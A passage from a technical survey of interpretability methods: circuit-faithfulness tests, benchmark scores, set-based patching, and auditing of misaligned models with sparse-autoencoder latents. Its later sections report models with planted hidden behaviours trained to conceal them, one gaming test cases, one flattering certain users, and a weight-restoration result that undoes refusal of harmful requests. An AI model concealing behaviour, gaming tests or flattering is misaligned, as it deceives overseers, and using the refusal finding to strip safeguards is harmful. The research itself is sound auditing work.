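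The independence test is the most useful of these for finding omissions. Suppose removing a circuit lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1 on easy prompts and from 1 to −2 on hard ones. The model gets every answer wrong, so the circuit would pass an ordinary removal test for completeness. But the logit difference is still higher on the easy prompts, which shows that the remaining components carry some information about the task.

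Two circuits compiled into toy models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text, found in a small transformer, passed independence and minimality. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object and later-year circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three, so the components outside each circuit still carried information about the task.

Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real relation. The test also removes the whole circuit at once, so {A, D} would pass. A circuit that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass the equivalence test.

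Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This makes it very unlikely that the circuit's faithfulness is due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. If a task needs 50 particular connections, a random 90% of the model includes all of them only about 0.5% of the time. A circuit with those 50 would nearly always be more faithful than a random one, even if it lacked every redundant connection.

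### The two scores in the MIB benchmark

Faithfulness also depends on the cut-off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

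with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at every size, its CPR would improve to 2 and its CMD would worsen to 1.

A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers, so omitting real parts of the computation improves CPR. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition based on the benchmark, in which the best method for indirect objects in GPT-2 small had a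 CPR of 2.43.

The two scores reported for a method can come from different circuits. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, one gradient method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. By the definitions above, a single series of circuits can't have a CPR greater than 1 + CMD, which is 1.04 here. The method must have selected different circuits for the two scores, so the excellent CMD doesn't measure the circuits that produced the high CPR.

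Neither score involves ablating part of a circuit, so neither measures completeness. The circuit {A, D} would match the model perfectly without B. CMD also stays low if the omitted components cancel, for example if one adds 0.5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 0.5.

CMD also gives little weight to the small circuits that people try to explain. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the connections and everything with 10% or more, its CMD would be about 0.07, similar to those of several leading methods on the benchmark's multiple-choice task. Random circuits score about 0.75, the same as if every circuit short of the full model recovered nothing.

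Competing for a low CMD may even encourage omissions. One of the strongest competition entries discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may have made the circuits behave more like the whole model, possibly by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. Such components could still be essential on some prompts.

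Mueller and colleagues could check for omissions directly in only one model, which they had trained to use a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best gradient method did this 81% of the time, a random ranking 44%, and exact patching of each connection only 28%. Yet exact patching had the lowest CMD of the methods they tested on identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small. A low CMD on one model therefore does not guarantee that a method will find the right connections in another.

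### Deleting the circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for a second mechanism is to delete the circuit and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), using unfinished sentences that call for either a person or a thing, such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". They scored each sentence by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

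In each of four models, they ranked the connections with a form of integrated gradients and chose the smallest tested circuit whose faithfulness was at least 0.85. They deleted that circuit, ranked the remaining connections and tested new circuits of many sizes. They then repeated the experiment, deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections. The last column of the table gives the faithfulness of the whole model without those 20.

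| Model | Best new circuit, original circuit deleted | Best new circuit, top 20 deleted | Whole model without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00007 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

This is a good check because it looks for a rival circuit, and it found almost nothing. Its main limit is that both searches used the same method, so a connection that integrated gradients underrates the first time may well get a low score again. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a backup might be spread over many more connections or appear only with other prompts or another score. The method can also perform badly. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' larger models, circuits chosen by a similar ranking kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy at copying, while ACDC circuits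 of the same size kept 79% to 99%.

This limit is less worrying given the last column, where all the connections outside the top 20 together recovered at most 6% of the effect. A subset of them could do much better only if the connections it left out were suppressing a working mechanism. This is fairly strong evidence that the models have no independent second route, at least under this type of ablation.

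The circuit could still be missing components that share a bottleneck with it. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-ranked. If all the relevant information passes through that connection, deleting it disables the components the search missed as well as those it found. The removal test likewise fails to reveal B because it also deletes D.

Punzo and colleagues' other experiments suggest that their circuits were incomplete. They tested the circuits on new sentences whose possible endings were names of people, places and organisations. The full models preferred people's names on 84% to 94% of the sentences, but the original circuits did so on only 5% to 52%. Most of the circuits worked much better when only the sentences or only the endings changed. So a circuit can pass the deletion test and still omit components that the model uses when the task changes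 slightly.

### Grading automated explanations

AI agents can now label a circuit's components, and researchers need a way to grade the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent received 20 prompts and a list of components from a published circuit. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran its own patching experiments and wrote a description. The system then grouped components with similar descriptions, and a second language model matched the agent's explanations to those in the circuit's original paper.

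The system did fairly well on six published circuits, but the agent only had to explain components that human experts had already selected. If the experts missed a head, the agent never examined it and lost no marks for leaving it out. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the list of components had 18 heads in six groups, which matches the published circuit without its eight backup name movers. An agent could get full marks on that task without discovering that backup heads exist.

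The grading also treats the experts' labels as correct. The published account of a circuit in Pythia-160M labels one head a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a better description would have lost marks for disagreeing with the label.

Claude may also have relied on memory, since it could list the heads in the indirect object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. To test this, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

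For an alternative that doesn't need expert labels, Haklay and colleagues tested whether heads in the same group are interchangeable. They gave one head another's weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They did this separately for the weights that control where a head attends and the weights that control what it writes, then averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

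A standard measure called the silhouette score then shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the heads in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group.

Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts on four of the circuits, but there was almost no relation on the fifth.

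This test can favour a grouping the experts didn't propose, but it doesn't check whether the description of each group is right. Self-repair could also distort the results, because if the rest of the model compensates for changes to a head, giving that head new weights will have little effect and it will seem interchangeable with almost any other head. Haklay and colleagues compared only heads that were already on the list. Measuring the distance from a listed head to the heads outside the circuit might reveal missing members of its group, but they did not try this.

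### What each test can detect

The table assumes that the researcher applies each test to a finished circuit or explanation.

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Missing parts that the circuit needs to reproduce the score | Redundant parts, or parts that the ablation leaves working |
| Removing the whole circuit | A separate route that still does the task | Missing parts that depend on something in the circuit |
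| Removing subsets from both circuit and model | Missing redundant parts, if the right subset is tested | Which component is missing |
| Independence | Task information left outside the circuit, even if the answers are wrong | Missing parts that depend on something in the circuit |
| CPR | Failure to find components that promote the answer | Missing components that oppose the answer |
| CMD | Circuits that do better or worse than the model | Redundant or cancelling omissions |
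| Searching again after deletion | A second circuit that the search method can find | Parts that the method underrates, or that share a bottleneck with the circuit |
| New sentences and answers | Missing parts that matter on the new prompts | Parts that matter only on prompts nobody tried |
| Agreement with published explanations | Labels that differ from the experts' | Anything the experts left out or mislabelled |
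| Swapping heads | Groups whose members behave differently | Wrong descriptions, or heads that were never on the list |

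## Ranking sets of components and sampling below the cut-off

Zhang and Wang's second-order corrections bring a component's score closer to its true patching effect. But a silent backup's true effect is zero, so it falls below the cut-off even when the estimate is perfect. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring components in sets. They can also patch a random sample of the components below the cut-off to estimate how much the filter missed.

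Scoring sets of components can reveal some that are missed when each is scored alone. Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination of ten heads from the indirect object circuit. The previous token head L4H11 had a single-head score of −0.020, but adding it to the most favourable combination raised the logit difference by 0.441. However, each extra head doubles the number of combinations, from 1,024 for ten heads to about a million for twenty and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

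*ProxySPEX* (2025) ablates only a sample of sets and uses the results to estimate individual effects and interactions. In a test on 96 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, each ablation took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, testing all 4,560 pairs would take just over two hours, and testing all 142,880 groups of three would take almost three days.

### Pinning the components that compensate

In *Slaying the Hydra*, published in October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score called the witness-integrated set effect. Each measurement patches a set of components, M, and pins some of the components downstream of it, W, at their values from the starting run. The pinned components, called witnesses, cannot compensate for the patch. Everything else recomputes as usual. For noising,

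effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with M at its corrupted values and W at its clean values)

The score averages this effect over many draws of M and W. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy does not throw, so her throw again counts as a cause.

In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers had a noising effect of 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14, so ranking by this effect would put the backups first. With witnesses, the order reversed, and the main name movers had an effect of 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

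Pinning restores the primary's score, but it can hide a silent backup. The table shows the effect of ablating each pair of components in the model with a primary P and a backup B, plus an added component N that does nothing.

| Ablated | Nothing pinned | Downstream components pinned |
|---|---|---|
| P and B | 1 | 1 |
| P and N | 0 | 1 |
| B and N | 0 | 0 |

One of the paper's rules scores a component by the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets of the same size that don't. With nothing pinned, P and B both score 0.5 and N scores −1, so the primary and the backup rank highest. With pinning, P scores 1, while B and N both score −0.5. Pinning therefore suits someone who wants to know which component produced the behaviour in the intact model, but finding out what could sustain the behaviour requires patching P and B together with nothing pinned.

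Random sets seldom contain the right combination of heads. A random set of 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contains a given pair about once in 54 draws, and all three name movers plus a given backup about once in 3,500. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, who developed the averaging method behind the score, warn of the same difficulty with witnesses in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). If very few choices of witnesses reveal a dependency, finding it by sampling can take as much computation as trying every choice.

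### How JuntaLearner searches for sets

To avoid wasting most of its draws, the *Hydra* team's search method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth patching:

1. Give every component an inclusion weight of zero.
2. Draw several sets of k components by adding random noise to the weights and taking the k largest.
3. Pin none, half or all of the components downstream of each set.
4. Patch each set and measure the average fall in the logit difference over a batch of prompt pairs.
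5. Use gradients to raise the weights of components that make the fall larger.
6. Move to a smaller k when the top of the ranking settles or the steps for that size run out.

By default, the set size k decreases from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 on GPT-2 small, and from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and 7 on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing. Smaller sets then separate the heads that caused the damage from those that happened to be in the same draw.

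The forward pass patches each selected head completely, so the measured effect of a set is exact. Gradients are used only to update the weights. The final ranking sums the gradients recorded during training instead of using the final weights, because the optimiser changes all the weights at similar rates, which hides how large each effect was. A cap on what any one step can add keeps a single lucky draw from determining a head's rank.

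On GPT-2 small, the last stage patches heads one at a time, so a silent backup again has no effect. It keeps any credit it gained from the larger sets but gains no more.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also learn a ranking over sets, but they train it to preserve the behaviour instead of destroying it. Each training step draws a random circuit size k between 1 and the number of components minus 1. It then turns the scores s into a soft mask,

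mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ + c)))

with c chosen so that the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Every value rises with k, so the circuits nest inside one another like Russian dolls.

The model then runs on the clean prompt, with each component's output set to

mᵢ × its normal output + (1 − mᵢ) × its corrupted output

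and gradient descent adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. A single training run gives a ranking for every circuit size.

This objective favours components that help the answer over components that oppose it. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference, another subtracts 1, and a third does nothing. The intact model scores 1, but a circuit with only the first head scores 2. The objective therefore favours ranking the opposing head last, below the one that does nothing.

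It also gives little reason to keep a backup once the primary is safe. In the two-part model, the output under the mask is

y = m_P + m_B(1 − m_P)

When m_P is 0.5, raising m_B increases the output at half that rate, so training can still get a signal from the backup while the mask suppresses part of the primary. When m_P reaches 1, the second term is zero and B adds nothing. JuntaLearner's usual objective tends to do the opposite. Removing P alone does no damage, so JuntaLearner's sets must include B too. But if two components form an AND gate, removing either one breaks the behaviour, so including the second does not improve JuntaLearner's objective, whereas Matryoshka attribution has to keep both.

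Training draws the circuit size k uniformly, so only about one step in 100 uses a circuit with 1% of the components or fewer. Yet those are the circuits people can read. Arora and colleagues found that drawing small sizes more often produced better small circuits but lowered CPR, the benchmark score that has no upper limit.

Preserving a behaviour is the right objective for some purposes. The same team used a version of the method to find which weight changes make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. When the top 1% of weights were restored to their values in the base model, the Instruct model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Restoring those weights is enough to change the behaviour, but restoring another set might be too.

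### Measuring necessity and specificity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two scores to faithfulness. The first, called kill, measures necessity:

kill = (Y(intact) − Y(circuit patched)) / (Y(intact) − Y(all candidates patched))

A kill score of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate. The score can exceed 1. By the figures in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, it is 1.29 for the 26-head indirect object circuit.

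The second score, net, measures specificity. It is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage that patching the same heads does to other tasks, with any improvement counted as zero. If a circuit has a kill score of 0.8 and patching its heads does 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 of the possible damage to four other tasks, its net score is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

The net score can reveal when a list is full of components that provide general support. On Qwen3-1.7B, integrated gradients sorted by sign matched the best methods on the kill metric for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three tasks. The heads it ranked highest were often the same from one task to the next.

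But a shared component can also be a real part of the mechanism. Induction heads belong to the indirect object circuit, and one of the other tasks is induction, so a correct circuit would lose points for including them. Selecting circuits by their net scores therefore adds another filter, which works against shared components.

The team summarises each score by averaging it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and capping it at 1. Going from 1 head to 2 counts as much as going from 12 to 24, so a method must rank useful heads near the top to do well.

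### How much of the loss comes from interactions

The team compared the methods on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of task and model. "Signed" rankings run from the most helpful head to the most harmful, and the others ignore whether a head helps or harms.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
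| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching (EAP), signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG), signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
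| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

On kill, tuned JuntaLearner leads unsigned integrated gradients by 0.23. Sorting the integrated-gradient scores by sign closes 0.07 of that gap, replacing the approximation with exact patching closes another 0.13, and learning over sets closes the last 0.03. For attribution patching, the same three steps close 0.17, 0.08 and 0.03. Most of the measured loss therefore comes from approximation and ignoring signs.

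Even the last 0.03 probably overstates the advantage of ranking sets. For each task and score, the tuned result is the best of between 24 and 76 configurations, so it is inflated by the winner's curse. With one default setting per model, JuntaLearner leads signed exact patching by 0.01 on kill and 0.01 on net, and has no lead on faithfulness. It did better on Llama-3.1-8B, where the default setting beat every attribution baseline on the average of each score.

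The gain from sorting by sign can come from leaving out real parts of the circuit. Removing a head that opposes the answer raises the logit difference, so including the negative name movers lowers a list's kill score even though they belong to the circuit. An unsigned ranking can therefore be better for explaining a behaviour even when it is worse for disabling it.

A more direct test of sets is to run JuntaLearner with single heads throughout. Using a statistical model of its training runs, the team estimated that shrinking sets did better than single heads on all three scores in all three models. Each of the nine differences was less than one standard deviation of its estimate, so the evidence is weak, though consistent.

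The evidence for pinning is weaker, and none of the three default settings uses it. Pinning every eligible head slightly lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, although the name-mover example comes from GPT-2 small. On Qwen3, it raised net by 0.7 standard deviations but lowered kill by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. The configurations with the best net scores on all five Qwen3 tasks used pinning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions, but they have not tested this explanation.

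These averages don't show that redundancy is rare. A list can get a high kill score without containing any redundant component, because breaking one indispensable step is enough. In the circuit where A and B both feed D, patching D alone gives a kill score of 1. On the indirect object task, patching the S-inhibition heads can do much of the damage, whether or not the list also includes the backups. A better test would count how many known backups each method recovers, which the *Hydra* paper's table doesn't do.

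Matryoshka attribution had the best faithfulness in its worst case (0.42, compared with 0.38 for tuned JuntaLearner) but did poorly on kill and net. This fits its training objective, which also partly explains its lead on the MIB benchmark. Its average CPR on the hidden test set was 5.6, while the next method scored 1.95 and a circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of its advantage came from circuits that outperformed the model. Their figures for the public test set imply an average CMD (where 0 is best) of 0.92, compared with 0.24 for untuned JuntaLearner. Matryoshka attribution still recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits on MIB.

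### Patching a random sample below the cut-off

Instead of looking for a better ranking, a researcher can check what the existing one left out. Suppose a filter keeps the top components and leaves 100,000 below the cut-off. The researcher patches 300 of these at random and finds none with a large effect, by a threshold set in advance. If 1% of the 100,000 had large effects, the chance of finding none would be

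0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n tests with no hits is about 3/n.

One percent of 100,000 is 1,000 components, so a filter that found 40 components with large effects might have found only 40 of 1,040, or about 4%. The filter's list can therefore be very incomplete even if a sample of 300 components below the cut-off contains none with large effects.

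Larger samples narrow the range slowly. Reducing the limit from 1,000 missed components to 10 takes about 30,000 patches. If only one component was missed, the researcher would have to patch 95,000 of the 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is nearly the full search that the filter was meant to avoid.

A sample that finds missed components also gives an estimate of how many there are in total. Three hits in 300 would suggest about 1,000, which is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but the researcher would have identified only three of them. The sample has to be random, because checking the 300 components just below the cut-off would test whether the cut-off is slightly too strict but would not find a saturated head near the bottom of the list.

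### AtP*'s bound on the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues use sampling to limit the size of a missed effect instead of the number of missed components. Their test patches many components at once:

1. Include each component in a random subset with a small probability p, such as 1%.
2. Patch the whole subset on a random prompt pair and measure the effect.
3. Repeat many times. Estimate each component's effect as the average for subsets that contain it minus the average for those that don't.
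4. Find the smallest value θ for which the data rule out an effect of θ or more for every component below the cut-off.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ". With 100,000 components and p = 1%, 5,000 runs would include each component about 50 times. The same number of single patches would test only 5% of the components, once each. In one of the team's tests, the bound revealed the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where the ranking had missed no component with a large effect, the bound kept tightening as samples accumulated, and this took much less compute per prompt pair than verifying the top 1,024 components.

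The estimate assumes that effects roughly add. If pairs of components interact, its expected value is

true single effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

A component with 1,000 interactions of 0.01 each would have an error of 0.1 at p = 1%. A smaller p reduces this error, but each component then appears in fewer subsets.

Small subsets also make dormant backups very hard to detect. In the two-part model, B has a single effect of 0 and an interaction of 1 with P, so its expected estimate is 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. This is correct for what the test measures, since patching B alone does nothing. The rule of three has the same limit, because a researcher who patched all 100,000 components one at a time would still record B as having no effect.

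Removing P in every run, as in conditional co-ablation, would expose B, but only if someone has already identified P. If the filter missed both, only one random subset in 10,000 contains the pair.

A bound on each effect also limits their total only loosely. If 100,000 components each had an effect just under 0.01, the effects could add up to almost 1,000. Patching components in groups is a better way to find many small effects that add up. Kramár and colleagues also tested a hierarchical search, which patches large blocks and repeatedly divides the most influential ones. With three-way splits, it could find a single important component among 100,000 in about 30 runs. It can fail if opposing effects cancel within a block, or if two redundant components are in different blocks, since patching either block then changes nothing.

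### Costs and choice of remedy

Exact patching is often practical for attention heads. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B it took seconds to minutes, and training JuntaLearner took two to eight times as long. On Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took 97 minutes on the slowest task, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. At the same speed, exact patching of every pair of Llama's heads would take about five weeks.

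Learned rankings should have a greater advantage when there are more components, because researchers can choose the number of training steps. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 steps to rank individual neurons at each token, where exact patching could need billions of runs. Neither learned method guarantees that the chosen number of steps is enough to find a rare combination. Testing a random sample of 300 components takes 300 runs per prompt pair, whatever the size of the model. However, the sample limits the share of components that the ranking could have missed, so the number it could have missed grows with the model.

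The right method depends on why the component scored low:

| Reason for the low score | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient gave a poor estimate | Exact patching, or a second-order correction | Someone has to choose what to check if checking everything is too slow |
| A backup hides the primary's effect | Pinning downstream components | Can hide the backup |
| A backup is silent while a known head works | Conditional co-ablation | Requires the known head |
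| Two unknown components do the same job | Removing learned sets, or combining noising and denoising | A removed set must contain every copy, and denoising can miss a backup that takes over only after damage |
| The behaviour is spread over many small effects | Patching low-ranked components in blocks | Opposing effects can cancel |
| Chance errors lowered the score | More prompts | Rare effects still average out |
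| The component does the same thing on both prompts | Other prompts, or zero ablation | Zero ablation can disrupt unrelated processing |

Learning over sets does not solve the last problem, because patching leaves the component's activation unchanged in any set. JuntaLearner, Matryoshka attribution and both kinds of sampling can therefore make such a component appear unimportant without removing it.

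## What an auditor can miss, and what a filtered list can support

An auditor examines an AI model to find out why it misbehaves, or whether it has a tendency nobody has noticed. A dictionary for a single layer can hold 2 million latents, far more than anyone can test, so the auditor has to filter them. Even if the filtered list is accurate about every latent on it, it can still mislead the people who rely on the audit.

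### Attribution on two misbehaving models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing faced this problem at OpenAI in December 2025. They studied a model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health advice, which also made it give malicious answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of the model's answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

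They then estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer. Let L be the answer's log-loss, which rises as the answer becomes less likely, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to the activation a at one token of the prompt. With d for the latent's direction and ā for the average activation over many prompts,

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Attribution is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the activation along d returned to its average. Suppose the activation is 2 units above average along d. If the loss gradient along d is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned one, the attributions are 0.4 and −0.2, a difference of 0.6. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over tokens and pairs, and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages, about one in 20,000.

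They tested these latents by steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. They steered the misaligned model away from each latent and steered a separate, well-behaved model toward it. GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the latents made the misaligned model behave better or the well-behaved one behave worse.

For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models, the filter OpenAI had used before. Fewer of these latents changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was smaller. This makes sense because a latent can become more active without affecting the answer. They expect the older filter to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things at once. The comparison shows which list contains more latents that change behaviour, but not how many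 such latents both lists miss.

They repeated the experiment on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, this time with 148 pairs, and attribution again gave the better list. The same latent came first in both experiments. It was also the strongest latent they tested at steering a well-behaved model toward either problem, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In web text, it responds most to heated political argument. Steering with it makes answers aggressive and inflammatory, so they named it the "provocative" latent.

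This is strong evidence that the direction can produce both problems. The attribution score and the tests on the misaligned model are better evidence of how much the direction contributed to the original bad answers, because steering forces a latent to a strength it may never reach by itself.

### The latents that nobody tested

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also steered with random latents and marked the typical range of their effects. Many of the selected latents fell outside this range, so their effects were not just what any disturbance would cause. But an auditor worried about omissions needs to know about rare latents, which the typical range doesn't describe. Even if 300 random latents had all been harmless, the rule of three would allow for up to 20,000 effective ones among 2 million.

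The formula shows which latents are likely to be missing from the list. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activation term is the same for both. If a latent stays at its average level throughout the prompt, it scores zero, however strongly it could steer the model. The score covers only the prompt, so if a latent becomes active only after the model has started its answer, that activity isn't counted. The filter also keeps only the most positive differences, which excludes latents with large negative ones that may be suppressing the bad behaviour.

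*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), shows what such a one-sided ranking can miss. The team ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered with the top 1,000, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona latent, responds to speech by morally questionable characters.

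In a follow-up, OpenAI tested the 1,000 latents whose activation had decreased most, looking for ones that could make misaligned models behave well again. The table shows where the ten strongest latents stood in each ranking.

| Ranking | Positions of the ten strongest latents | Number in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase | 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401, 573 | 4 |
| Largest decrease | 1, 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860, 950 | 3 |

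A cut-off at 100 would have excluded more than half of the strongest latents in both cases. Even the cut-off at 1,000 looks too strict for the decreases, because two of the ten strongest came from the last 150 positions. More strong latents probably rank just past it. For the increases, none of the last 427 latents were in the top ten, which is a little more reassuring.

The latent whose activation decreased most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. It is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. The original ranking excluded it because its activation had decreased. Testing only whether latents could cause misalignment might also have missed it, since many of these protective latents have little ability to make a normal model misbehave.

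Two rankings can also give a rough estimate of how many effective latents both have missed. Suppose attribution finds 40 effective latents, activation difference finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. Attribution has then found half of the effective latents on the other list. If it also found half of all effective latents, there are about 80 in total. The two lists contain 50 of them, so both methods missed about 30. The true number would probably be higher, because both methods select for unusually active latents and so tend to miss the same ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report how much their lists overlapped.

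The source of the random latents determines what a random baseline tests. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares latents chosen for their meaning with 50 chosen at random, both drawn from the 200 latents whose activation had shifted most. The figures average each latent's best misalignment rate while the answers stayed coherent.

| Model | Latents chosen for their meaning | Random latents from the same shortlist |
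|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Reading the labels clearly helped, and a large shift in activation was by itself a poor sign that a latent mattered. But all the random latents had passed the first filter, so this baseline provides no evidence about the latents ranked below 200.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure what an audit misses if they planted the behaviour themselves. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports one such test, using a dictionary trained jointly on the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. Each latent has a direction in both versions, and the relative lengths of the two directions show whether the latent belongs mainly to one version. In all ten models, a list of just the top three latents by this measure included ones with a causal effect on the planted behaviour.

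Latents outside the top end of this ranking consistently failed to change the models' behaviour, so the cut-off seems to have been in the right place. A clear gap also separated the top latents from the rest, and it did not appear in a control without a real fine-tuning difference. A gap like that gives an auditor a better reason to stop than a round number does.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the auditor did not know what to look for. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or scepticism about AI regulation, and trained it not to confess. Four versions of the training for each behaviour produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

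One of the agent's optional tools showed it sparse-autoencoder latents after two rounds of filtering. The tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and took the top 50 latents at each token. Another language model then removed tokens whose latents had no common theme.

This tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to complete.

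Latents did help in one case. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs without them and in eight with them, because latents about governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

The failures had different causes. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The tool found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, so the filter had kept the right evidence, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating.

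Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped reveal this. Generic prompts probably don't include anyone who claims to work at Anthropic, so the relevant latents may never have become active. Changing the cut-off cannot recover a latent that stays inactive on every audit prompt.

These results depend partly on the agent used, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make more use of the same tools. However, the planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. Behaviours that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find.

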